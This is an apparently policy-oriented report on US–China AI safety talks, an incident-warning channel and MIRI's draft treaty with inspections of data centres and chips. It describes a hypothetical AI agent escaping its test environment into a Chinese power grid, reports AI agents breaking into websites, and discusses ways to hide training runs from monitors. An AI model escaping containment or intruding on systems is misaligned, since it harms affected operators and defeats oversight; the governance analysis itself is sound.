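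The White House did not define "incident" in its September fact sheet. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash would count. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had named the people who would staff the channel or explained what would happen after an alert.

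Some Chinese officials seem to want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, drew on conversations with people involved in the talks. It said the November round should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if a government fails to report. It also argued that the channel could not remain a verbal promise. The commentary is a fair guide to what well-connected people in Beijing want, but not an official Chinese proposal.

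Neither government has published a requirement to answer messages, or any rules about keeping records or showing them to legislators. Even the secretive US–Soviet commission of 1972 had written regulations, and six congressional committees received the understandings it reached. Congress may take more interest from January 2027, because the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Its committees could ask for a list of alerts sent and received, without the technical details.

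Even with better rules, the channel would not be a joint monitoring body of the kind that has inspected factories or discussed suspected breaches. Neither country has published a promise about its AI systems that the other could accuse it of breaking. If Chinese officials reported an accident, they would be giving a warning that the Americans had no right to check, and they would break no known rule by staying silent. The closest comparison is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, although those exchange messages that treaties require. Bodies that would inspect data centres have only been proposed.

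The understanding on military AI is closer to a commitment, but the channel would do little to verify it. An American officer who saw a Chinese drone attack a ship could not tell just by watching whether a person had approved the attack. The Chinese text of September also included a promise of a separate memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication. Questions about drones might fit better there, but Xinhua's summary did not connect the memorandum with AI.

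### An agent in the wrong network

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, often online. Suppose an American company is testing one, and it gets out of its test environment and into the computers of a Chinese electricity company.

The Chinese engineers may notice first. They would see an intruder using rented servers in the United States, but might not be able to tell whether it was an escaped AI agent, a criminal gang or an American spy agency. Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure about an hour to report a serious intrusion, so officials in Beijing could know the same morning.

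The American developer may take longer to tell its own government. A 2025 California law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under that law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so an intrusion that hurts no one might not have to be reported. Beijing could therefore ask the US government about an incident before the government knew about it. The US government could fix this without China's agreement by setting a shorter deadline for developers to report to a federal office.

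Bessent wants either side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. In this case the United States would send the warning. But its officials would first have to ask their own intelligence agencies whether the intruder was theirs, and those agencies may not want to answer. A warning would also show China which of its systems an American agent could enter. Officials might easily spend a day on these questions while the agent was still active.

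If they did call, they would then have to show that the intrusion was no attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, supports a hotline but thinks it is unclear how either government could give that assurance. The Americans could offer several kinds of evidence:

- **Early notice.** An attacker would rarely announce an intrusion that the victim had not found. This is probably the best evidence, but it works only if the warning comes before the discovery.
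- **The agent's activity records.** Chinese engineers could compare the times and files with those on their own machines. A match would show what the agent did there, but not why.
- **The developer's instructions.** These might show that the company had given the agent a harmless task. They could also be forged, and the company would want to keep some of them secret.
- **A shutdown at an agreed time.** If the intruder vanished at exactly that minute, the Chinese would know that the Americans controlled it and were willing to stop it.

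Developers could make forgery harder by computing a short digital fingerprint of each day's records and depositing it with an outside organisation. If a developer later changed a line, the fingerprint would no longer match. A matching fingerprint would prove that nobody had edited the records since the deposit, but not that they were complete or truthful.

None of this would rule out the possibility that a spy agency had disguised its work as a failed test. But the Chinese would only need enough doubt about an attack to hold off retaliating while their engineers investigated further. The SA-5 radar dispute of the 1970s also ended without proof of what the radar activity was for.

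The same case would be harder if the agent ran on a Chinese model. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, so the operator might be a student in Brazil, and the developer in Hangzhou would have no record of what the agent did. If each government had to warn about "its models", Beijing would have to warn about incidents it could not see. It would be more practical to make the country where the operator or the servers are responsible for warning, and to ask the developer's country for technical help.

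American officials may also be too quick to suspect China. According to Frudd, Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models. OpenAI, an American company, had already acknowledged that its agents had broken into several websites. Bessent leads the American side of the channel, so his overlooking this is a bad sign, though he was defending chip restrictions at the time and may be more careful in private.

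### Third countries

One of the sites OpenAI's agents entered was an Australian government data portal. This was less serious than an attack on a power company, but it exposed a gap in the two-party arrangement. Under either version of the September agreement, the United States could have warned China about the agents but had no obligation to tell Australia.

The two governments could fill this gap by agreeing that whichever of them learns of an incident will tell every affected country at the same time as it tells the other. Most countries already have a computer emergency response team that exchanges warnings with foreign teams, so they would not need a new organisation. The rule would also help Washington and Beijing, because an affected country such as Australia might hold the records that showed what an AI agent had done.

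If the two governments warned dozens of others at once, the warning could leak before engineers had fixed the weakness that the agent used. They could instead tell the affected country immediately and the others after the repair. Beijing might accept such a rule, since Yuyuan Tantian wanted more countries to have a voice in AI discussions. Washington might object to anything that looked multilateral, but telling Australia that someone had broken into its computers would fall well short of global governance.

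### Skill and authority

In both countries, the people leading the talks are not the people who know how to investigate a rogue agent:

| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the dialogue | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Vice-Premier He Lifeng |
| Testing models | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | State-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
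| Handling intrusions | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI | The national computer emergency response team and the public security ministry |
| Regulating AI companies | No single federal regulator | The Cyberspace Administration of China |

The American testing centre has examined both American and Chinese models, but it depends largely on companies' cooperation. The FBI can get a court order for a company's records, but it investigates crimes and has no general role in AI safety. Bessent can reach the president quickly, and his department can impose sanctions, but the government's AI engineers work elsewhere.

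China's internet regulator has more power over companies, since it can order them to change or withdraw a service. That should make it easier for Beijing to get answers from a Chinese developer. But Beijing may be no more willing to pass them on, because the regulator's officials would be admitting that a system they supervised had gone wrong. An American diplomat would also have trouble knowing whether a reply came from engineers or from the security ministries.

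The governments made the dialogue part of the trade talks, which has advantages because those talks meet often and their leaders have the presidents' attention. But AI safety may become a bargaining chip. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If it collapses, either side might also stop answering messages about AI.

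A permanent duty officer in each country would reduce that risk. The officer would confirm receipt, find the right engineers and send back what they knew, but would not negotiate. It would be sensible to put the officer with the cyber emergency teams, which work at night, and leave disputes to Bessent and He.

### The maritime talks and the border group

The two countries have some experience with a channel that stops when relations are bad. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up annual meetings and working groups on safety at sea, with special meetings if both sides agreed. It set no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave. Officers used the meetings to discuss dangerous encounters and ways of communicating, but they could not settle the main dispute over whether American forces could gather intelligence off the Chinese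 coast.

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Diplomats negotiated the crew's release, and the maritime group did not hold a special meeting about the collision until September. The group was more useful for slower work, such as reviewing at its annual meetings how well both forces were following the rules of behaviour that the two ministries agreed on in 2014.

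Its attendance record is poor. The Chinese delegation missed a scheduled session in December 2020 after a disagreement about the agenda. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled the talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. After the 2001 collision, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, also restricted most military exchanges with China.

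Telephone lines between the two governments have had the same problem. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused because it thought the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. Chinese leaders often treat contact as something the other side earns by good behaviour, whereas American officials tend to see it as most necessary when relations are worst. This difference could also prevent the two sides from talking during an AI incident.

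China accepted a stronger arrangement on its land borders. In April 1997 it signed an agreement in Moscow with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit the forces within 100 kilometres of their common frontier. The agreement had two parties because the four former Soviet states acted as one. Each side could keep no more than 130,400 troops in the zone. The two sides exchanged figures every year and inspected each other's units, and a joint control group oversaw the exchanges and inspections.

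The five defence ministries have occasionally announced meetings and inspections over more than two decades, usually with few details, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the group missed any sessions or how it handled a suspicious figure. It seems to have met more steadily than the maritime group. The five countries had settled most of their border disputes or were about to, and relations between Beijing and Moscow were improving.

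The border agreement is useful evidence that China will accept foreign military inspectors when it wants the deal. It is weaker evidence that China would accept them for AI, because inspectors can count tanks and both sides gained from moving troops away from a quiet frontier. The incident channel is more like the maritime talks, because it connects two rivals who have not agreed on any limits.

### Is a modest start enough?

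One reason to start small is that a proposal for joint inspectors would probably end the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supports dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Modest steps could still reduce the danger. Each government could test its own companies' models and compare methods with the other. Neither would have to trust the other's results, because a Chinese laboratory that learned a better way to stop agents from escaping would have its own reasons to use it. Officials would also get to know each other, as Argentine and Brazilian engineers did before ABACC existed. Yuyuan Tantian adds that both sides could learn from every reported incident, and that without such cases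 nobody can see how the risks are changing.

Comparing tests carries some risk, because a method for finding out whether a model can help build a biological weapon may also show how to get that help. The two sides could avoid this by starting with tests that deal with escaped AI agents and leaving those that deal with weapons until later.

Critics think this is far too slow. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says it cannot wait until 2027. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese business publication Caixin (2026), makes a narrower proposal that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. A warning channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so it does not make a dangerous release less likely.

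The channel may also make both governments look more responsible than they are. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected more controls on Chinese technology anyway. The November chip restrictions will have strengthened their suspicion of American motives. Kratsios's statement suggests that some American officials see the dialogue as the limit of cooperation rather than its beginning.

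Abiri is probably right that rules for developers should be the next subject, but they will take time, and the channel should not wait for them. The two governments could agree within weeks on a rough definition of an incident, an office at each end and a deadline for confirming receipt of a message. None of this would require either side to reveal a secret or trust the other. They could also test the channel, as Washington and Moscow did every hour with their Cold War hotline. Even a weekly message would show whether anyone was answering.

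## The governing and inspecting bodies in draft AI treaties

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to let the other inspect its data centres, but private researchers have drafted treaties that would require both to allow it. The main draft centred on the two countries comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Its researchers believe that artificial superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. The draft would ban the largest training runs, put almost all specialised AI chips under supervision and restrict research that could make powerful AI cheaper to build.

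Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta released the draft in November 2025. Scher had co-written the 2024 study of how the two governments could check each other's compliance with a deal on AI. In the conference version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the draft. They offer the text as a goal to work towards and its numbers as best guesses.

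### Two votes and a technical body

The draft sets up an Executive Council for political decisions and a Coalition Technical Body for daily work. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. Other states could join the agreement without getting a seat.

Under Article III, "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members." Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's Director-General can change a training limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

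There are few rules on staff. The Council appoints the Director-General for "a four-year term, renewable once" and can recall them. The technical body starts with seven divisions, for jobs such as tracking chips and checking how people use them. The rules don't set the number of staff, their nationalities or how the body recruits them, whereas ABACC's officers are half Argentine and half Brazilian. The Council's members fund the regular budget.

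The draft does not say where the body would be based. It requires only that the monitored data centres be accessible to inspectors, for example within twelve hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Negotiators would need to agree on a location early, since even Geneva eventually stopped being acceptable to both Washington and Moscow.

Article X requires the technical body to protect "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets". But the same article commits the United States and China to use their intelligence agencies to run their own checks, and the technical body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". Both governments would receive every declaration, chip register and inspection result, including those from other countries. The public would get very little. The draft requires no annual report, though the Director-General can release details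 of AI model tests if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

A government that suspects a breach, or objects to how another government is applying the agreement, can send the other government a query. The other government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the first government is not satisfied with the explanation, it can take the matter to the Council. Governments cannot appeal to a court or to arbitrators, and companies have no right of appeal.

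The technical body has staff and can order a training run to stop, so it is an administering agency, though a weak one. Under the draft, governments do most of the inspecting and the technical body coordinates them. The draft's commentary justifies this arrangement on the grounds that centralising only what must be centralised lets each government keep as much independence as possible.

### A training run of 10²³ operations

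The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training runs below 10²² operations need no permission, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and larger runs are illegal. A Shanghai company that wanted to train a new translation model with 10²³ operations would therefore need approval and monitoring, though the run would use only about a fortieth of the operations the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. On the draft's assumptions, a thousand H100s, the Nvidia chips the draft uses as a unit of computing power, could finish the run in a little over a day.

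The Chinese government reports the run to the technical body beforehand, since the company cannot apply by itself. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total operations. Technical staff can read the data on site under supervision, and a log records what they open. If the company refuses to give them enough access, the technical body can deny the run. The technical body also approves in advance a list of small changes the company may make during training.

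An American and a Chinese inspector then go to the data centre. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must give written permission, and either can refuse or ask for changes. The inspectors may not take away data or storage devices. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It shares what it learns about the run with both governments.

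Before training starts, the American inspector has great power over the company, because the draft sets no deadline for a decision and does not require the inspector to give reasons. Beijing could complain to the Council, but the United States could block any decision there. Once training starts, Beijing has the advantage. Read literally, the Council members' veto over the technical body would let China cancel a pause order, and the draft has no rule for withdrawing permission that an inspector has given. A cautious inspector would therefore have good reason to refuse permission before training starts.

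An inspector could also refuse to approve a run in order to slow down a competitor. The best protection is reciprocity, as at Magna and Votkinsk, because American companies would need Chinese signatures for their own runs. Reciprocity works only while both countries have a similar number of runs waiting for approval.

If the company wanted to adapt an older model instead, the draft would count this as post-training and ban it above 10²³ operations. The limit is lower because many powerful models are already available to download. Governments cannot recall them, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them much.

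The company could also cheat by secretly using a group of chips too small to be monitored. The draft exempts groups of up to sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It estimates that sixteen chips would take about a week to reach the monitored threshold and two years to reach the banned one. At that rate, a secret run of 10²³ operations would take about 73 days. The draft makes runs of this size illegal without permission, but it relies on national police, informants and intelligence agencies to catch them. This is a reasonable compromise if the danger comes from much larger runs.

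### The same treaty with fifteen seats

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's website has a global treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It). Its drafters admit they are "not well-versed in international law". Much of the treaty's wording matches the US–China draft, but it creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member states, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat.

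| Subject | US–China draft | Global draft |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the Council | The United States and China at first | Five for the UN Security Council's permanent members, ten elected |
| Council decisions | Consensus | Usually a majority, with no veto |
| Who does most of the inspecting | Governments, coordinated by the technical body | The agency |
| Permission for a run of 10²³ operations | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Approval by the agency, or 30 days without a reply |
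| Information about declared runs | Goes to the United States and China | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |
| Amendments | Consensus of the Council | No member state may object |
| Who pays | Council members | All member states |

The global draft protects an applicant better. The agency can extend the thirty-day period any number of times, but a government can appeal to the Director-General or the Council against excessive delay.

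The two drafts differ even more on challenge inspections. Under the global draft, eight of the fifteen Council members can send inspectors to a suspicious site in China or the United States. Under the US–China draft, both Council members must agree, so each can block an inspection of its own territory. The accused country can also reject individual inspectors, as it can under the global draft. North and South Korea gave each host a similar right to refuse, and they never carried out an inspection.

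The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty's "red light" rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A quota could achieve a similar result in a two-member council. The draft already limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in each country. If the United States and China could each use some of these without the other's consent, both would face a real threat of inspection without having to accept an unlimited number.

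Scher and colleagues propose such a small council because they want the voting rules to reflect where power over AI lies, and because they think fewer members can change the agreement more quickly. They are probably right that neither power would join a council that could outvote it on its own military sites. But the draft gives the two powers few peaceful options when they disagree. If Washington had good evidence of a secret project in China and Beijing vetoed an inspection, Washington could impose sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council, where China also has a veto. After that, it could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

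### A body for two countries only

A strictly two-state body would avoid some of these problems, but there seems to be no detailed public American or Chinese proposal for one. In its commentary before the November 2026 talks, Yuyuan Tantian asked for rules on reporting incidents, not for joint inspectors.

The nearest thing to a proposal is MIRI's path to its full agreement. The two governments would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, send each other confidential reports on their most important AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. Under the draft's appendix, the reports would be annual and would cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the locations of the data centres, but would not include the models themselves. Later the two governments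 would test ways of checking what AI chips are doing. The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel is a small step in the same direction.

MIRI does not assign these tasks to a joint body, but a consultative commission could handle them. Suppose the United States gives notice of a training run that should take six weeks, and Chinese analysts see the data centre drawing full power for ten. When their delegation asks why, the Americans reply that hardware failures forced the company to restart the run twice. Both sides might then agree on how to report restarts, and the commission would not have needed to inspect any code.

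The next step could be a joint verification centre, preferably in a third country, where American and Chinese engineers would try to fool each other's cameras, seals and chip monitors. Both sides would learn which equipment they could rely on, and neither would have to open a working data centre. It would make sense to start this work before any treaty, because the US–China draft cites an estimate that chip-based monitoring strong enough to resist a government would take two to five years to develop.

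Other researchers want a joint body that would itself build AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes an international project with an effective monopoly on artificial general intelligence. The project's model is Intelsat, the organisation governments created in the 1960s to run a shared satellite network. One aim of the project is to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The project would be closer to the atomic authority the United States proposed in 1946 than to a monitoring body.

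### Which checks need a joint body

Governments could do some of the monitoring in these drafts by themselves:

| Check | What one government can do alone | What it needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Finding large data centres | Look for buildings, power lines and heat from space | A promise not to hide them |
| Finding small groups of chips | Use spies, informants and investigations of smuggling | Sales records and access to sites |
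| Counting chips at a declared site | Very little | Visits by inspectors |
| Checking what the chips are doing | Very little | Constant access, agreed equipment and records of the work |
| Checking for banned research | Read publications and listen to defectors | Interviews and auditors inside companies |
| Changing the limits | Tighten its own | A joint decision |

Satellites are useful for data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, because each chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home. They are less useful for data centres with a thousand chips, and the draft does not rely on them for those with a hundred. Below that size, governments would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and visits.

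None of this strictly requires a joint staff. National inspectors could count chips as they once counted missiles, and a consultative commission could agree on the forms they use. Each government could offer asylum to informants on its own.

A permanent joint staff would be most useful for checking what chips are doing. Chips exchange far more data with each other when training a new model than when running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore fit slow network cables that allow a data centre to run existing models but make training impractical. They could also ask the operator to declare its work, then rerun a sample of it themselves on chips they trust and compare the results.

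Someone has to choose the samples, keep the trusted chips secure and replace equipment that engineers have learned to fool. If the two governments did these jobs separately, every data centre would have two sets of monitors, and each side would suspect the other's monitors of spying. A joint team is more practical, as long as engineers from both countries can take the equipment apart.

Disputes about the equipment would be expensive because the draft requires the owner to switch chips off if nobody can verify what they are doing. At Votkinsk, missiles could leave the plant while the two sides argued about the X-ray machine. An AI company might have to turn away customers during a similar argument, so it would press its government to give in or use its veto.

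The draft is also better suited to detecting training than to checking what finished models do. According to its August 2025 commentary, it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to bring about superintelligence. Negotiators would need to revisit that judgment. If models in use can do serious AI research, inspectors must find out what those models are working on, which could expose the private data of millions of users.

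### Inspectors and trade secrets

An American company would have reason to worry about a Chinese inspector reading its training code, because the ban on removing storage devices would not stop the inspector from remembering useful ideas. The approved list of techniques reduces this risk. A company needs permission to use any other technique in a run above 10²² operations, so the inspector would mostly see methods that the technical body already knew. The company's choice of training data might still be valuable to a competitor.

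Article X poses a bigger threat because it gives both governments everything the technical body receives, which could include model checkpoints. This can conflict with Article XIII, which prevents governments from obtaining models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators could fix this by listing exactly what the two governments receive and excluding models, code and training data. Verification would lose little, since inspectors from both countries would already have checked the code on site.

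Article VII allows sensitive sites, such as military data centres, to have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Without a rule like this, neither defence ministry would accept the agreement. But a government that wanted to cheat would choose a site where inspectors could see least. According to the draft's commentary, having different rules for different sites might also look unfair.

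### Limits on researchers

Article VIII would restrict research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI, sharply reduce the computing power needed to build it, or produce better AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Most arms control treaties restrict governments and their contractors, but Article VIII would also apply to people such as university students.

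The technical body's Research Controls division would decide which restricted topics researchers could pursue under monitoring and which were illegal. Governments would have to punish people who did illegal research and stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it. The division could also reclassify topics, so a doctoral student's lawful project might later become a crime. She could ask the division to explain the rule, but the draft doesn't give her a hearing or an appeal.

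The MIRI researchers dislike restricting research but argue that limits on chips would soon fail without it. They estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of control, governments would have to lower the sixteen-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Governments would then need to monitor home computers, which the draft's commentary calls "certainly not morally desirable".

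That is a strong argument for some restriction if the trend continues and superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, but it does not justify denying people a hearing. A treaty could require public notice of new restrictions, allow time to finish or change existing projects, and let researchers appeal to an independent panel.

The burden would also depend on how widely governments applied the rules. The draft's commentary estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and around a million work for the most relevant hardware companies. Monitoring the AI companies' technical staff might be manageable, but monitoring a million hardware workers would require something close to a permanent security service for an industry.

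The same restriction could affect American and Chinese citizens very differently. Since 1946, the United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but its courts have never settled whether this violates free speech. An American researcher could challenge an AI research ban on similar grounds, with a much better chance of success than a Chinese researcher would have.

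### Interviews and informants

The technical body could arrange interviews with people who used to do restricted research, place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations, and track where researchers worked. The global draft in *If Anyone Builds It* goes further and allows the agency to monitor researchers' "whereabouts". The US–China draft omits that word and adds that a researcher's home government may oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. This might stop foreign officials from bullying the researcher, but few researchers would reveal a secret project in front of an official from the government running it. A lawyer of the researcher's own choosing would protect her better.

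The rules for whistleblowers cancel confidentiality agreements that would silence an informant, forbid retaliation, and require member states to offer asylum to informants and their families. The technical body must keep informants' identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary.

The clause on sharing information weakens this protection. Suppose an engineer in Chengdu reports a hidden data centre, and the technical body removes her name before passing the report to Washington and Beijing. If only twelve people knew about the site, Chinese officials might identify her from the details. Arresting her would be a violation under the draft, but China could block the Council from finding one. An American informant would face the same problem with the United States.

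Northern Ireland's Independent Monitoring Commission handled a similar danger by relying on legal immunity and refusing to confirm whom it had met. An AI treaty could let the technical body withhold informants' reports from the accused government and tell that government only what it needed to know to answer the charge. The two powers would then have to trust the technical body more than the present draft requires.

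Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course creates more. They argue that a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give a few people unmatched power. Only readers who think superintelligence may come soon and that this agreement would prevent it will find this comparison persuasive. The draft's commentary also suggests narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. An annual public report of the number of inspections, refusals and complaints in each country would be an easy first step.

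### Countries without a vote

Much of the industry that the United States and China want to monitor is outside both countries. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make these chips, and South Korean companies are among the few large producers of the memory they use. Even if the United States and China agreed on a treaty, they would still need permission to station inspectors at these companies' factories.

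Scher and colleagues expect that countries with this kind of influence might join the Council. Until then, the Council could invite them to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote. For Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, the draft's commentary suggests the solution used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

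Member states without a Council seat would have to register their chips and accept inspections. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could amend the agreement for everyone by its own consensus. A member that disliked an amendment could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its monitored chips and any advanced chip-making equipment. A country that never joined would normally be unable to buy AI chips from members.

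The right to use force is the hardest to defend. Article XII allows a member to sabotage or attack facilities in any country, including one that never joined, if the member has credible evidence that work on superintelligence there breaks the draft's rules. The member should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. It must explain its action publicly and stop once the threat has ended, and the Council reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. But if the United States and China were the Council's only members, it could not condemn an attack by either without the attacker's vote.

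The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Many governments deny that self-defence covers a threat that is not yet imminent, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that has not accepted it. In a follow-up post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition. The comparison fits the members, who choose to join, but a coalition has no authority over non-members.

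The MIRI researchers reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Scher and colleagues call even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms people at every task. They expect other countries to join once those countries understand the danger, partly in return for security and access to AI chips. Countries have tolerated emergency rule in wartime, and someone who accepts that estimate might tolerate it from two powers. To anyone who thinks the danger is remote, the draft would look like two rich countries keeping a valuable technology under their own control. American officials who oppose global governance would also dislike it, because it gives China a veto over American companies.

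Another objection is that the draft has no proper plan for ending the ban. The draft suggests conditions, such as years of success in making AI systems do what people intend and strong protection against misuse, but leaves the decision to the Council. Even if a country without a seat argued that the danger had passed, either Council member could keep the restrictions in place.

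## What comparative studies and opinion surveys show about trust in monitoring

The US–China draft would let each country's inspectors into the other's data centres. Each government would learn more about the other's conduct but would reveal some of its own secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, does not account for why states so often refuse the unrestricted inspections that could remove that fear.

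### When inspections reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman answer with a mathematical model of two states, in which the host could secretly build weapons and the monitor could respond with war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. Both would spend less and face less risk under a deal in which the host stays unarmed and the monitor gives it better terms in their dispute.

The deal has to meet two requirements. Inspections must make the monitor likely enough to catch cheating that the host won't try it (the transparency requirement). They must also not teach the monitor so much about the host's weaknesses that it would rather use the knowledge in a war or an arms race (the security requirement). The host complies if

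δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is the most the host can expect to lose by cheating. S is the value the two states save by keeping the deal, which the monitor can give to the host as a reward or take away. λ is the chance that a year of secret arming succeeds, after which everyone knows about it. τ is the chance that the monitor catches an attempt before it succeeds, and δ is the weight the states give to next year relative to this year. The right side is the temptation to cheat, where W is what a newly armed host could get, V is what it gets if the monitor punishes it, and k is the cost of arming for a year.

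As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the disputed issues are worth 1 a year and each state values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. Without inspections, a conflict would leave the monitor with 5 and the host with 3, and destroy the other 2. A host that had armed could get 8. Secret arming costs 0.1 a year and has a one-in-five chance of success.

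The monitor has a 20 per cent chance of catching an unfinished attempt through its own intelligence. Inspections raise that chance, but every ten percentage points they add also shifts 0.5 of the value of a conflict from the host to the monitor, because inspectors see where the host is weak.

The host can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 3.5 to it, so the deal must give the host at least that much. With these numbers, the monitor will then keep the deal only if a conflict is worth no more than about 6.1 to the monitor.

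| Chance of catching an attempt | Host's expected loss from cheating | Host's expected gain from cheating | Value of a conflict to the monitor | Who breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no inspections) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 5.0 | The host |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 5.5 | The host |
| 40% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 6.0 | The host |
| 45% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 6.25 | Either |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.07 | 6.5 | The monitor |
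| 60% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 7.0 | The monitor |

In the row for 40 per cent, the chance that cheating comes to light within the year is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.52, and the host would then lose 2. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.52 × 2, or about 0.94. The host gets 8 if arming succeeds and 2 if the monitor punishes it, a difference of 6, so its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.2 × 6 − 0.1, or 0.98. The host cheats because the expected gain is larger than the expected loss.

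The host will comply only if its chance of being caught is at least 48 per cent, but the monitor can be trusted with the access only up to 42 per cent, so no level of inspection satisfies both conditions. Both states would keep the deal at 40 per cent if the inspectors learned less about everything else, so that each ten points shifted only 0.1. The host's expected gain would then fall to 0.84, below its expected loss, and a conflict would be worth only 5.2 to the monitor.

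In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, a host that cheats sets off the same arms race it would have set off without a deal, so the monitor loses nothing by trying one. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

In the basic model, the monitor may miss cheating but never suspects an innocent host, a simplification that matters more for AI than for missiles. The conclusions still hold with a modest rate of false alarms, but a deal gets harder to sustain as the rate rises, because the host may be punished even if it is honest. A training run that overran because of a hardware failure could set off a false alarm.

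The trade-off is worst when the banned item is small, quick to make or similar to something civilian, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. A ban on producing bomb material is therefore easier to check than a ban on making the material into bombs, which could happen quickly at any military base and look like ordinary explosives testing. AI has both problems, because companies use the same chips for permitted and forbidden work, and the models inside a data centre are among its owner's most valuable secrets.

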